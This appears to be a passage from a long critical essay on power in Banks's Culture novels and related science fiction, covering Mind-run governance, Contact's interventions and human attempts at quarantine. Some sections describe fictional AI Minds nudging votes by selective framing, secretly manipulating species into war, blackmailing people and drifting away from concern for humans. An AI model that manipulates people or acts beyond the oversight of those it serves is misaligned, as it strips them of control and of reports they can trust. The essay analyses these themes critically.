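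Egan gives a different reply in *Diaspora*, whose citizens think mass colonisation is pointless because a mind that can build any landscape inside a polis has little to gain from a second star. They also reproduce slowly and with great care, which weakens selection. Slow reproduction is a stronger defence than the citizens' opinions, but it has to hold in every polis. If dissenters founded a polis devoted to expansion, the Coalition's respect for autonomy would make it awkward to stop them. A population can also change its mind, as Carter-Zimmerman did when the burst gave it a reason to travel to the stars, though it went to learn and not to settle.

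Banks accepts that expanders will appear. In the Culture stories they range from ambitious empires to machines that try to turn everything they touch into more of themselves. The conquerors tend to get bored, and older civilisations outwit or reprogram the rest. Boredom is the weaker safeguard, because a simple copying machine can't get bored and a posthuman could edit the feeling out. Policing by older civilisations is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the expander wants.

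Policing works only if somebody stronger notices in time. A machine that doubles every week becomes about a thousand machines in ten weeks, which a powerful fleet might destroy, but more than four quadrillion in a year. Banks's galaxy has had powerful civilisations for so long that a new expander usually has older neighbours. The first expander in an empty region would have none, and the Vile Offspring grow up in such a region. The refugees around the brown dwarfs have no police either, and Aineko, the nearest thing they had to a powerful protector, has promised not to come back.

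## Do humans and machines govern Banks's Culture together?

Unlike the refugees at the end of *Accelerando*, humans in the Culture have many powerful protectors, and they often live inside one, since a ship is the body of the Mind that runs it. Humans, drones and Minds are formally all citizens with one vote each, but the Minds do most of the governing. Banks was open about this, telling the literary magazine Structo (2010) that the Culture is "a Mind-run society" in which people are "if not in charge, then involved".

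### Why space might produce such a society

In his 1994 essay, Banks argues that neither states nor corporations could keep control of people in space for long. On a planet, a state can surround a rebellious town, cut off its supplies and wait. A siege achieves little against a ship or habitat in space, which has to be almost self-sufficient just to survive, and a ship can also leave. An outright attack is easy, because vacuum is deadly and life support is fragile, but it destroys whatever the attacker hoped to tax, and killing rebels as an example tends to create more of them.

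People in a space habitat are surrounded by vacuum, so they all rely on the same hull, air and machinery. Banks expects this to change how they treat property and each other over generations. His summary is "socialism within, anarchy without". The Culture began when ships and habitats formed a loose alliance to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from.

Banks's argument is more convincing about anarchy than about socialism. In space, whoever controls the air supply can threaten everyone who breathes it, and dissidents can't slip across a border. Shared danger at sea did not make ships socialist, since for centuries naval captains could have their sailors flogged.

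Banks admits that the Culture's founding is the point where its history could most easily have gone the other way, and he assumes that earlier rebellions failed. He argues, though, that the rulers have to win every time and the rebels only once. If each rebellion had a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 45 would succeed is about 90%. But a free habitat can still fall to a tyrant later, so its freedom has to be protected continually. In the Culture, artificial intelligences do much of that work. They appeared at around the same time as its people moved into space.

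### Votes, manners and slap-drones

Any citizen can call a ballot on any issue at any time. If the issue affects only part of a habitat, every human or machine that can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. People make their case on a free information network. A supervising machine, such as the Hub, the artificial intelligence at the centre of an Orbital, then usually carries out the decision and monitors the results. Humans take turns as liaison officers, with little executive power. Banks says the Culture tries to give people less power the more they want it.

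The Culture relies on manners instead of laws. Neighbours stop talking to an offender, leave them off guest lists and publish sarcastic articles about them. A murderer is offered treatment and given a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they don't kill again. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, explains to a foreigner that this also means "social death". The critic Alan Jacobs discusses the passage in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis. A slap-drone is plainly coercive, though mild compared with present-day prisons. In his own essay on the Culture, Banks describes no trial or appeal.

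Machines take part in family matters too. If a parent mistreats a child, which includes denying them an education, people close to the child may hold a small vote and take over supervision, usually with the local Mind's help. The rules for misbehaving machines are similar to those for people. According to Banks, the few artificial intelligences that turn out antisocial can choose between cooperating in their own redesign, accepting a more limited role, and going into restricted exile. No conscious machine has to do drudgery, because the Culture gives that work to computers too simple to be aware of it.

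Humans have less democratic say aboard ships. The ship is the Mind's body, so a binding vote on its course would be rather like voting on where somebody else should walk. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a larger park or a detour to see a supernova. He thought a human captain would be as ridiculous as a flea giving orders to a human.

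### What the Minds control

An Orbital can eventually hold about fifty billion people, and its Hub has one vote among them. Banks told David Conyers (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011) that most of the Culture's citizens are human, so in principle humans could outvote the machines on anything. Humans in Hanson's scenario would have almost no say if votes were weighted by thinking speed.

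But the Hub also runs the factories, transport, communications and library, and it can talk to every resident. Anyone who wants to know whether a proposal would work has to ask a machine. If 49% of residents support the proposal, the Hub needs to persuade only one resident in fifty to raise support to 51%. It might manage this without lying, just by choosing the order in which it mentions the facts. Residents would struggle to tell this from honest advice, which also changes people's minds.

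Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, describes the Culture as an anarchist civilisation in which intelligent machines largely manage common affairs. Both parts of this description are right. Nobody holds an office that entitles them to give orders, but the machines make many decisions without a vote. In *Look to Windward*, for example, a Hub Mind decides to end its own existence. The New Atlantis notes that it first makes sure a successor of its choosing will look after the Orbital, though the residents could presumably have called a vote on the matter.

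The Culture does not always put war to a vote. Its ships and habitats held ballots on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire. But in *Excession*, a small group of Minds secretly manipulates the Affront, a cruel and expanding species, into an act of aggression that would justify a war, without consulting the population. Fetlińska (2018) observes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* that the machines deal with the important problems while the biological population is "blissfully ignorant" of them.

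Minds can also put pressure on individuals. Gurgeh cheats at a game because he can't bear to lose to a much younger player. He is then blackmailed into a dangerous mission, apparently by Minds from Special Circumstances, the secret service inside Contact. The Culture punishes people mainly through their reputations, so proof of cheating gives strong leverage, and Minds are well placed to collect it.

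Their own character restrains the Minds most of the time. For nearly all of the Culture's history, artificial intelligences have designed their own successors within broad limits. Banks writes that their makers design them to want to live, experience and understand, and to find their existence and their own thinking rewarding. He doesn't list obedience or affection for humans among these traits.

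According to Fetlińska, Banks explains in *Look to Windward* that anyone building a mind that might far surpass their own should avoid making one that loathes them. The Culture's machines therefore keep something of their makers' character and values. Some civilisations tried to build "perfect" minds without this inheritance, but the minds almost immediately Sublimed, leaving the ordinary universe. The builders were not harmed, but they had nobody to help them run anything. On this account, the Culture's Minds stay partly because their makers biased them towards staying.

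### A border around each person

The Culture's firmest boundary is the privacy of each person's thoughts. A Mind could easily read a living brain, but almost all Minds consider it disgraceful to do so without permission. Fetlińska quotes Banks's statement in *Excession* that thought and memory were "practically the only form of private property the Culture recognized".

The ship *Grey Area* breaks this rule by looking into people's minds to uncover genocides, and it torments one old perpetrator with dreams of what his victims suffered. The other Minds despise the ship and call it *Meatfucker* instead of using its chosen name, even though many readers will feel that the man deserves his punishment. In *Look to Windward*, an enemy agent arrives on an Orbital with the means to destroy its Hub hidden in his head. The Hub obeys the rule and leaves his thoughts alone, even though billions of people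 live there. The plot fails because the Culture detects the weapon in another way.

The rule against reading people's thoughts gives humans in the Culture a protection that the characters of *Accelerando* lack, since Aineko feels free to model and manipulate anyone he likes. It is weaker than the protection in Egan's Konishi polis, where no other software can alter a citizen without permission. A human in the Culture could not prevent a Mind from reading their thoughts and would not notice if it had, so they have to rely on other Minds to find out and to care.

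The rule also forbids Minds only from looking inside people's heads. Nearly everyone carries a terminal for talking to the local Mind, and these terminals make it hard to get away with a crime. The New Atlantis notes that citizens can tell a Mind to stop listening to their conversations, and that it appears to comply. But a Mind that has chatted with somebody daily for a century can probably predict much of what they will do without looking inside their head.

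Machines have the same privacy. This seems fair, but it makes a conspiracy among Minds harder to discover, because the honest Minds can't read the suspects' thoughts.

### Who can leave

The Culture has no way of forcing a dissatisfied ship or habitat to stay, and apparently no wish to. The largest secession came just before the Idiran war, when the minority that had voted against fighting declared itself neutral. This Peace faction never fully rejoined. Banks says many of its members preferred to stay outside as long as the majority refused to renounce force. The faction still has millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems. Even two hundred Orbitals, each a fifth full, would house two trillion people.

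Another group, the Zetetic Elench, left because they want the societies they meet to change them, whereas the Culture often tries to improve those societies. They took ships and Minds with them and remain on good terms with the Culture. Some populations never leave completely, and people can consider themselves only partly members. In *Excession*, the *Sleeper Service*, a huge ship that has officially left the Culture, still works for it in secret.

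A group that leaves the Culture with its ships gives up very little. Each of the largest ships carries everything the Culture knows and can make anything the Culture can make, so nobody can force the group to return by cutting off its supplies. Banks's argument about habitats applies here too, but to habitats that are now vastly more capable.

People who leave the Culture on their own have a harder time. Banks imagines a megalomaniac who gets hold of a starship without an artificial intelligence and sets off to become emperor of a backward planet. Contact may follow him and stop him from harming the inhabitants, which is why most such people settle for elaborate games. Anyone who moves to another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival to protect the hosts from newcomers who would start with too great an advantage. Genar-Hofoen, a human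 diplomat in *Excession*, leaves with Contact's approval and gets what he wants most, a new body as a member of the Affront.

Under these rules, leaving is harder for people who object to machine rule itself than for pacifists. Pacifists can leave with their Minds and keep their whole way of life, but humans who want to live without Minds have to give up nearly all their wealth and capability, because the Minds provide most of it. They are free to go, but probably only a small, determined group would.

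Moving to a different ship or Orbital is far easier, and it may put some useful pressure on the Minds. They judge each other partly by how well they treat the people in their care, and well-regarded ships are the usual candidates to run an Orbital. If a ship's residents kept leaving, other Minds would want to know why. Moving lets residents escape a bad Mind, but not Minds in general.

### Are the humans pets?

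The first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, follows an enemy of the Culture named Horza, a shape-changing mercenary who works for the Idirans although he doesn't believe in their god. His main complaint about the Culture is that machines govern it: "You're ruled by your machines. You're an evolutionary dead end" (Goodreads, *Consider Phlebas Quotes*, a collection of passages entered by readers). Banks told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him for her doctorate on the Culture, that he had bent over backwards in this book to present the opposing view.

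The second half of Horza's complaint is weaker. The Culture's people have gone through ages when they lived largely in virtual worlds or redesigned their bodies almost beyond recognition. They look human in the novels because that shape has come back into fashion. The first half is harder to answer, because Banks writes in his own voice that starships don't need people and that their status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

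In The New Atlantis, Jacobs makes the more careful case that all power lies with the Minds, who oversee the Culture's language, entertainment and even its citizens' hormones. The Minds designed the language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. When Gurgeh spends a long time speaking a foreign language, a drone notices changes in his personality. Jacobs also points out that the Minds often misjudge other civilisations, and he suspects they are mainly good at managing people who already speak their language and use their drugs.

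His point about drugs is overstated. Each person controls the glands that produce them, and Banks thinks a society would learn something if most of its people chose to be intoxicated most of the time. His point about language is better. Banks told Roberts that Marain contains encouragements to think clearly and humanely, and so is not culturally neutral. Every language and every school shapes the people who grow up with it, but this is more worrying when the designers also run everything, even if they mean well.

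Banks had several replies. In Conyers he repeats the line about pets but adds that humans, in a way, give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". Excession supports him with a ship, quoted by Fetlińska, that has become fascinated by its passengers, writes to its favourites after they leave, and gossips with other ships about how their lives turned out. This shows real affection, but many people would describe their dogs in much the same way, so it doesn't rule out the comparison with pets.

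Banks stressed in an interview with Roberts that technology in the Culture is at people's command and that nobody has to work to eat. This answers the charge that the Culture's humans are exploited, but not the charge that they are pets, since pets don't have to work either. He also conceded that the Culture does good works elsewhere because it can't satisfy the urge not to feel useless from within itself, which implies that most of its humans aren't needed at home.

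A few humans among the Culture's trillions help the Minds govern. In *Consider Phlebas* they are called Referrers, and their judgement is so good that the Minds consult them on high-level decisions. In Conyers, Banks advises everyone else not to compete with the machines. Machines can do everything better than humans except be human and, arguably, have fun, so humans should concentrate on those. People in the Culture paint and compose because they enjoy it, although almost any Mind could do it better.

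The Culture's humans also do things that no Mind has arranged, which suggests they are more than pets. In *Look to Windward*, a famous composer's concert has too few seats, and perfect simulations don't satisfy people who want to be there in person. As The New Atlantis recounts, they trade favours for tickets, inviting people they can't stand to dinner and even agreeing to go camping with them. The Orbital's Mind is delighted that they have reinvented money.

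Unlike pets, the Culture's humans can vote, move out, choose their own bodies and decide when to die. They are more like a rich, elderly man whose staff run his house, manage his accounts and tell him what is in the newspapers. He may live very well and still get his way whenever he insists. But he could dismiss his staff and hire others, while the Culture's humans could replace their Minds only with other Minds.

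How much this matters depends on what freedom is. If people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, the Culture's humans are among the freest in fiction. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, because a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The Minds clearly have that power over humans, and the main check on any one Mind is the opinion of the others. By Pettit's standard, the humans are not fully free, although they are very well treated.

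### How long the goodwill has to last

Banks expected the arrangement to last for thousands of generations. He wrote that the Culture settled into a steady state thousands of years ago and has reached a civilisational "main sequence", the astronomers' term for the long middle period of a star's life, when it burns steadily.

Banks credits self-correcting mechanisms, and in his best example, anyone in the Culture can change sex over about a year. If society treated women worse than men, more people would choose to be men, and the obvious imbalance would increase pressure to treat women better. Nothing comparable corrects an imbalance between humans and Minds. A few people become machines, but most citizens regard becoming a Mind as eccentric or even rude, so the population can't drift towards whichever side is better off.

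The humans also have little to bargain with. Hanson's ems have a selfish reason to respect human property, because they rely on the same courts and markets as humans. The Minds need no human labour or capital, and their ships would fly just as well without passengers. They depend on their hardware, so they can't ignore the physical world, but they can maintain that hardware themselves.

The mixed society therefore depends on the Minds continuing to care about people, and each generation of Minds has to pass that concern on to the next. If the Culture had renewed its designs every fifty years for nine thousand years, and each new generation had kept 99% of the last one's concern for humans, only about 16% of the original would remain. Banks avoids this outcome by having the Minds correct one another, as they do when they shun the *Grey Area* or offer an antisocial machine a redesign. This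 works when only a few Minds deviate, but if most of them slowly lost interest in humans together, the same pressure would fall on those that still cared. Humans would keep their majority in every ballot, but they would depend on the Hub still being willing to carry out the result.

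## How do Banks's advanced civilisations deal with weaker ones?

The weaker civilisations that the Culture finds depend on the goodwill of Minds they could not resist. The Culture's own humans do too, but they can vote, complain or move to another ship. The weaker civilisations have none of these options, and many do not know the Culture exists until it has already decided what to do about them.

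### Contact and Special Circumstances

The Culture's Contact section finds and studies other civilisations, and interacts with them if it thinks this wise. Banks calls it "almost a civilisation within a civilisation" and says it is no more typical of the Culture than an armed service is of a peaceful state. Contact's secret service, Special Circumstances, does the work that breaks the Culture's own rules. It sometimes nudges a society towards a more equal form of government, or organises coups and civil wars in the hope of better results later, according to *A Political History of the Future* (2018), an essay on Banks's science fiction. The philosopher Joseph Heath explains in *Why the Culture Wins* that the name is an excuse, since whatever happens in special circumstances sets no precedent.

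Banks invented the Culture partly to employ Zakalwe, the mercenary in *Use of Weapons*. He told Roberts that he needed an employer that was on the side of the good guys but willing to hire Zakalwe for dirty work. From the beginning, he wanted the Culture to be able to prove with statistics that it was generally doing the right thing when it interfered without permission.

The case for interfering is that the Culture can prevent a great deal of suffering with little sacrifice. One of Contact's largest ships can do at least as much as a large state. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can save a drowning child by getting their clothes muddy ought to do it, and the Culture would give up even less by helping. Heath contrasts Contact with the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose Prime Directive forbids interference with less developed worlds. He finds it morally counterintuitive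 to sit back while a dictatorship defeats a democracy that a more advanced neighbour could easily help.

Banks accepted that this can look patronising. In the interview with Roberts, he compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor who takes a basket of bread to the villagers. But he added that her husband's control of the estate may have helped make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture did nothing to cause the misery it tries to relieve.

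Unlike a drowning child, who wants to be pulled out, a society may not want its government overthrown. In Egan's *Diaspora*, the fleshers refuse help because they mistrust the people who offer it. The Culture's Special Circumstances intervenes without asking, so societies have no chance to refuse its help.

### Earth as a control group

In *The State of the Art*, a Contact ship called the *Arbitrary* secretly surveys Earth in 1977, and its crew disagree about what to do next. Diziet Sma wants the Culture to reveal itself and help. Her colleague Linter likes Earth so much that he gives up his bodily enhancements to live as a native. Another, Li, proposes destroying humanity with a tiny black hole. The ship sends the BBC World Service an unsuccessful postcard request for David Bowie's "Space Oddity", although it could have filled every radio channel on the planet.

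Contact decides to leave the Earth alone as a control, so that it can compare the Earth's history with those of planets where it has interfered. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) lists among the series' typical plots the decision to leave a planet untouched and see how it evolves.

The decision follows from Banks's insistence on statistics. Suppose 10% of planets at the Earth's stage wreck themselves if left alone, and Contact's help would lower this to 8%. By the usual standards of medical trials, Contact would need to help about 3,200 planets and leave another 3,200 alone to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Banks's galaxy contains tens of thousands of species that might develop space travel, so a study of this size is possible.

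But one more planet adds very little to a control group of thousands, and its inhabitants suffer all the harm. More than ten million children under five died on the real Earth in each year of the 1970s, mostly from causes that the Culture could have removed. Doctors ask patients to consent to a trial and stop it early if the treatment clearly works, but Contact does not ask for consent, and Sma thinks it already knows enough to help. She loses the argument, but the novella suggests that choosing not to interfere is also a decision about who lives.

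The policy evidently didn't last, since an appendix to *Consider Phlebas* is presented as part of an information pack for Earth, approved by Contact and dated 2110.

### An empire that rests on a game

In *The Player of Games*, the Empire of Azad is cruel to its subjects and chooses its rulers by tournament. About every six years, some 12,000 players enter the main series of an extremely complicated board game, also called Azad. The results determine their rank and careers, and the winner becomes emperor. The Azadians believe the game represents reality so well that a player's style expresses a political philosophy, and that the best philosophy wins.

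Gurgeh has had two years to learn the game when Special Circumstances sends him to play against people who have studied it all their lives. He plays as the Culture would govern, and he keeps winning. When the emperor faces defeat in the final, he tries to kill Gurgeh and dies when a drone deflects the shot. The empire then collapses without further action by the Culture.

Of the interventions in Banks's work, this one succeeds with the least harm. A war might have killed huge numbers of Azadians and united the rest behind their rulers, but Gurgeh discredits the rulers by the test they chose themselves. The method depends on an unusual weakness. Heath describes Azad as an extreme case of a culture and its institutions fitting together, so that when one part fails, everything fails. A government that also drew its authority from elections, religion and wealth could have survived losing the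 game.

Gurgeh learns only afterwards that the Culture sent him to bring down the empire. The Azadians did not choose the change either, and the novel ends too soon to show much about who governs them next. John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that people who receive their freedom from foreigners seldom keep it, because they lack the habits they would have learned by winning it themselves. Banks gives Special Circumstances a brilliant way to remove an emperor, but removing him does not give the Azadians those habits.

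### A chain of mentors

Other powerful civilisations besides the Culture take an interest in weaker ones. *Matter* takes place mostly on Sursamen, an ancient artificial planet made of nested hollow spheres, where the Culture has no jurisdiction. The Sarl, humans with a king and early industry, live on the eighth level. A species called the Oct mentor the Sarl, the Nariscene supervise the Oct, and the Morthanveld, who are roughly the Culture's equals, supervise the Nariscene.

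In principle, this is a sensible way to handle large differences in power. Each species deals mainly with neighbours it can more or less understand, and a more advanced species can restrain a mentor that abuses its position. The Bridgers in *Diaspora* deal with differences between minds in a similar way.

The Oct abuse their position anyway. They use the Sarl's army to conquer the ninth level so that they can dig up something in a buried city there. They believe it is one of Sursamen's builders and their own ancestor. The Nariscene and the Morthanveld reluctantly approve the takeover after it has happened. The buried object is actually a weapon left by another vanished species. It kills everyone nearby and heads for the planet's core to blow Sursamen apart.

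The chain fails because information has to pass up through the species with the most to hide. If the Oct and the Nariscene each passed on seven warnings out of ten, only about half of the Sarl's warnings would reach the Morthanveld. Technology leaks down the chain, and by the end several species have obtained weapons from the level above their own.

The rescuer, Djan Seriy Anaplian, comes from outside the chain. She is a daughter of the Sarl king, but she left home fifteen years earlier and joined Special Circumstances. She dies destroying the weapon. Her brother's servant, Holse, survives and goes home to enter politics with the Culture's secret backing. Covert influence by one power therefore replaces, at least in part, supervision by several, again without the Sarl having any say.

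### The war on Chel

Banks's clearest example of an intervention that goes wrong is in *Look to Windward*. The Chelgrian species had lived under a caste system for thousands of years. According to *Caste War*, an article in Fandom's fan-written encyclopedia, the Culture secretly supported a movement for equality but underestimated how bitterly the lower castes resented the upper ones. Once the caste restrictions ended, newly armed members of the lower castes took revenge, and civil war followed.

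Accounts of the death toll differ. Publishers Weekly's review of *Look to Windward* and a blog review, *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), both put it at five billion. Johnson, who hosts a podcast on classic science fiction, gives four and a half billion in about 50 days. His figure is more precise, and the reviews probably rounded it up. Banks himself speaks of "millions" in a comment quoted on his website, but he was talking informally and can't have meant it as a count. Johnson's figure works out at about 90 million deaths a day, more than in the whole of the Second World War.

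In the same comment, quoted in *Look to Windward was published in 2000*, Banks blames overconfidence. Contact and Special Circumstances were so used to succeeding that the art had become succeeding with minimal resources, and on Chel they left too little margin for error. Banks says it is "not good enough" for them to plead that they had little experience of predators and that a caste system is unusual in such an advanced species.

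Roberts asked Banks whether the Chel disaster proves that the statistical approach is fundamentally flawed. Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, and that the failure goes into the statistics and makes later interventions more cautious. He also called the disaster nearly unique.

Even a nearly unique disaster can outweigh many successes. Suppose that 99 interventions out of 100 save 40 million lives each, and that the hundredth ends like Chel. The 99 successes save almost four billion people in total, which is fewer than the failure kills. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If each intervention carried a 1% risk of such a war, an agency would have a 37% chance of completing a hundred interventions without one. The Culture has presumably interfered far more than a hundred times, but its records were a poor guide to a society unlike the others. A review of the novel in Strange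 Horizons makes the more general point that neither good intentions nor the Minds' intelligence can guarantee a good result.

The Culture has apologised for billions of deaths and admits its guilt, which many real governments would not. But nobody else can hold it to account, and the Chelgrians who try to do so choose mass murder. Their priests teach that the war dead cannot enter heaven until an equal number of the enemy have died, so the plotters send an agent to destroy a Culture Orbital. Its Hub suspects that some of the Culture's own Minds helped them, to stop their society from growing complacent. Despite its apology, the Culture still wants to deter further attacks. After the plot fails, it sends an assassin that turns into a swarm of insects and eats the responsible priest from the inside.

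Banks dedicated the book to veterans of the Gulf War, and Publishers Weekly thinks the parallels with American foreign policy are probably deliberate. In real life, Banks opposed every war Britain fought in his lifetime except the one over Kosovo, according to his friend Ken MacLeod, whose recollection Norman reports in the doctoral thesis *The Culture of 'The Culture'*. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because Banks could believe that a wise and selfless power should sometimes interfere and also that no such power exists on Earth.

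### Hells on somebody's land

Several societies in *Surface Detail* record the minds of the dead and run them in artificial afterlives. Some of these are Hells, where the dead suffer endless torture. The Pavuleans, for example, use the threat of Hell to control the living. Other civilisations want to abolish the Hells, and the two sides agree to fight in a simulation to avoid a real war. The winner will decide whether the Hells may continue.

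The Culture detests the Hells but stays out of the war and promises to accept the result. This bargain seems reasonable, because a simulated battle can test the two sides' skill without killing anyone, and a settlement that the major powers respect should last longer than one imposed by force.

After decades of fighting, the side that opposes the Hells is losing. Its commanders first try to hack the simulation and then take the war into the physical world. An agreement to settle a dispute by a contest is secure only if each side would rather lose than break the rules. It is hard to imagine these commanders accepting any defeat, because they believe that keeping their word would leave countless conscious beings in torment forever.

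The war can spread into the real world because the Hells run on physical machines. About 70% of them are on the country estate of Joiler Veppers, the richest man in a fairly minor civilisation, who has collected the hosting contracts over a century. He has secretly arranged an attack that will destroy the hardware and be blamed on the Culture, because the contracts would be worthless if the anti-Hell side won and he has no other way out of them. Culture agents pretend to defend the estate while ensuring that the attack succeeds.

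The Hells show why a digital population would want to keep copies of itself in several places, as the polises in *Diaspora* do. Whoever owns the building that houses a virtual world can end it, whatever its inhabitants or their enemies have agreed. The end of the Hells leaves their victims better off, but it also gives the Culture the result it wanted, after it had promised to respect a contest its side was losing. Other civilisations therefore have reason to be wary when the Culture next offers to stay out of a conflict.

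### When the Culture is the weaker party

*Excession* puts the Culture, usually the stronger party, in the weaker position. Banks introduces the idea of an outside context problem, a threat so foreign to a society's experience that the society could not have prepared for it. His example is a prosperous island tribe with no serious rivals. One day an iron ship trailing steam sails into the bay, and its crew announce that the islanders are now subjects of an emperor. Most civilisations meet such a problem just once, he writes, "in the same way a sentence encountered a full stop". One of his inspirations was the computer game *Civilization*, in which an enemy battleship can turn up while the player still has wooden ships.

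In *Excession*, the Culture faces a perfectly black sphere that seems to be older than the universe and resists every attempt to examine it. Some of the Minds, the wisest beings in the Culture, use the sphere as bait to secretly manipulate the Affront into war. Banks compared the behaviour of some of the Minds in the book to that of barbarian kings who hear there is gold in the hills. Under pressure from something stronger, the Minds scheme against their neighbours much as weaker civilisations do.

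The *Sleeper Service* heads for the sphere with a fleet of 80,000 warships, and the sphere releases a wave of destructive energy towards it. With no effective weapon left, the ship transmits a complete copy of its own mind into the sphere. The wave stops, and soon afterwards the sphere disappears. In the epilogue, the sphere turns out to be a bridge for travellers between universes. It has also been judging whether the local civilisations are ready to learn what lies beyond their universe, and it concludes that they are not.

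The visitor thus treats the Culture as Contact treated the Earth. It studies the Culture, finds it wanting and leaves without explaining. The ship survives apparently because it lets the visitor see everything it is, though it does so in desperation, without knowing whether that will help. Such openness relies on the stronger side's goodwill, and the islanders could have opened their temples and storehouses to the men from the steamship and still ended up paying the emperor's taxes.

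### Leaving the universe to the neighbours

A civilisation that has outgrown its neighbours can also leave the physical universe. Banks told Roberts that Subliming means moving into the tiny extra dimensions that string theory describes, and that he meant this as science, not religion. He called Subliming "ultimately" selfish, and the Culture has put it off to stay and do some good.

When an advanced civilisation Sublimes, or leaves the material universe, its weaker neighbours lose a threat without a fight, but they also lose a protector. The civilisation leaves its possessions behind. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, the Gzilt, who almost joined the Culture when it formed, are about to Sublime. Two younger species, the eel-like Liseiden and the insect-like Ronte, arrive before the Gzilt have left and compete for official permission to take their technology and infrastructure. The Culture sends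 ships to say goodbye to the Gzilt and watch the scavengers.

The Gzilt have little reason to choose their heirs carefully, since they won't have to live beside them. But each scavenger could gain in a few weeks what might otherwise take it centuries, and could then use it against the other. Something similar can happen when an empire withdraws from a province and leaves its arsenals behind. About one Gzilt in a thousand stays, which in a population of ten billion would be ten million people. They would have to share their worlds with whichever species won the permits.

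The departure also depends on a lie about the holy book that made the Gzilt feel special. The book was an experiment by an alien scientist, and a Gzilt politician has people killed to keep this quiet until everyone has gone. A group of the Culture's Minds finds out and decides not to tell. The Gzilt leave as planned, without learning something that many of them would surely have wanted to know first.

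### Does the Culture exist to spread itself?

Heath's essay explains this interference in a way the Culture's citizens would dislike. He argues that through most of history, a culture spread because it helped a society work well. Roman and Chinese culture outlasted their rivals largely because they supported strong institutions. Today nearly every country has accepted a market economy and a bureaucratic state, so the large modern cultures differ little in how well they make a society work. They compete increasingly on their ability to get people to adopt them. Heath borrows the idea of a meme from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who pointed out that a chain letter can spread well without doing its readers any good.

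In Banks's novels, machines have solved scarcity and crime, so the Culture's way of life no longer has to do anything useful to survive. According to Heath, the culture that remains is the one that spreads best. The Culture attracts individuals with pleasure and freedom, and it changes whole societies through Contact, which he calls its reproduction mechanism.

Heath argues that Contact keeps doing good works because they give the Culture's people a purpose. These people can have any body, any skill and any amount of leisure, so they find it hard to say why one choice matters more than another. He thinks this is why the Culture fought a war that killed 851 billion, although the Idirans had expected it to give up quickly. An Idiran victory would have destroyed the belief that gave meaning to the lives of the Culture's people. He compares the Culture to the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek*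 who absorb every species they meet, except that the Culture thinks it is only helping.

The novels give him some support. In *Use of Weapons*, the retired politician Beychae tells Zakalwe that the Culture wants others to be like it, and probably believes that machines should run every civilisation. Contact also works against people it calls "carbon fascists", who deny that machine minds matter. The New Atlantis reaches a similar view by a different argument, describing the Culture's philosophy as liberalism "as large as possible".

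Banks appears to reply to this in his essay, where he writes that the Culture generally does not encourage immigration because it looks too much like "a disguised form of colonialism". Contact wants other civilisations to develop their own potential, so it tries not to take their most talented people or turn those civilisations into "miniature versions of the Culture". Individuals and even whole civilisations occasionally join, but only if there is a particularly good reason and Contact expects no trouble with the neighbours.

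The point about immigration does little to weaken Heath's argument, which is about the spread of values. A talented Azadian who moved to an Orbital would add one person to the Culture's thirty trillion, but at home could spread its ideas among people who would never listen to a foreigner. An organisation that wanted to convert the galaxy might discourage immigration for this reason.

The remark about miniature versions contradicts Heath, and the Culture's size supports it somewhat. If the Culture's founding species had 100 billion members between them, its population has grown 300-fold to thirty trillion, doubling about once every 1,100 years. The most contagious culture in the galaxy ought to have grown faster. Neither the Azadians nor the Sarl join the Culture at the end of their novels, or hand their government to Minds. Even so, Azad, Chel and the Sarl are all pushed in the Culture's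 direction, towards equality and away from inherited power. Contact may sincerely want each society to develop its own potential, but recognise that potential only when it resembles the Culture.

A commenter under Heath's essay noticed a weakness in his theory. Every society tries to pass on its way of life, so the comparison with the Borg could apply to all of them. How a value spreads also doesn't determine whether it is good. When the British navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade in the nineteenth century, it spread British opinions, but it also freed enslaved people.

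Heath does establish that the Culture's confidence that it does good is poor evidence that it does, because its citizens would feel just as sure if the Culture were merely reproducing itself. Statistics help less than Banks hoped, since the Culture chooses what to count as a good result. Norman disputes that the Culture is an empire and thinks constant self-examination keeps it from becoming one, but on Chel the self-examination came after the war.

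A society that Contact left free to become something the Culture disapproves of would be better evidence for Banks. The Gzilt come close, because the Culture lets them Sublime even though it thinks Subliming is selfish, and its Minds keep quiet about a secret that might have changed the Gzilt's plans. But the Gzilt are old friends of the Culture with powerful warships of their own, and the Culture never shows the same restraint towards Azad.

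## What happens in stories where humans try to close the border?

The rulers of Azad let Gurgeh in because they did not realise what Contact had sent him to do. In four other works, humans know about a more capable neighbour and try to close the border against it. They use an armed quarantine, a ban on advanced technology, a trade embargo and juries that screen imported inventions.

### The forts around Jupiter

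*The Cassini Division* (1998), by Banks's friend Ken MacLeod, is set in the 24th century, when a socialist Solar Union holds the inner Solar System and posthumans hold Jupiter. These Jovians, or "fast folk", began as people who uploaded themselves and sped up their thinking. Publishers Weekly's review of the American edition describes them as godlike and possibly insane.

The posthumans in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* took Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, to pieces. They also built a wormhole and, according to Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division*, copied people's minds by force and used the copies as labour. They then broadcast viruses from Jupiter that shut down nearly every computer on Earth. Allbery (2023), in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, points out that plagues, politics and religious fundamentalism also contributed to the collapse that followed.

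In *The Cassini Division*, a military force of the same name keeps the posthumans on Jupiter. From forts in orbit, it destroys anything that rises out of the planet's atmosphere. It can't shoot down the viruses the posthumans send by radio, so it computes on mechanical machines with parts a few nanometres across, which the viruses can't infect. The quarantine also confines humans, because the viruses deny them most of the Solar System's resources, according to the publisher's summary on Books from Scotland.

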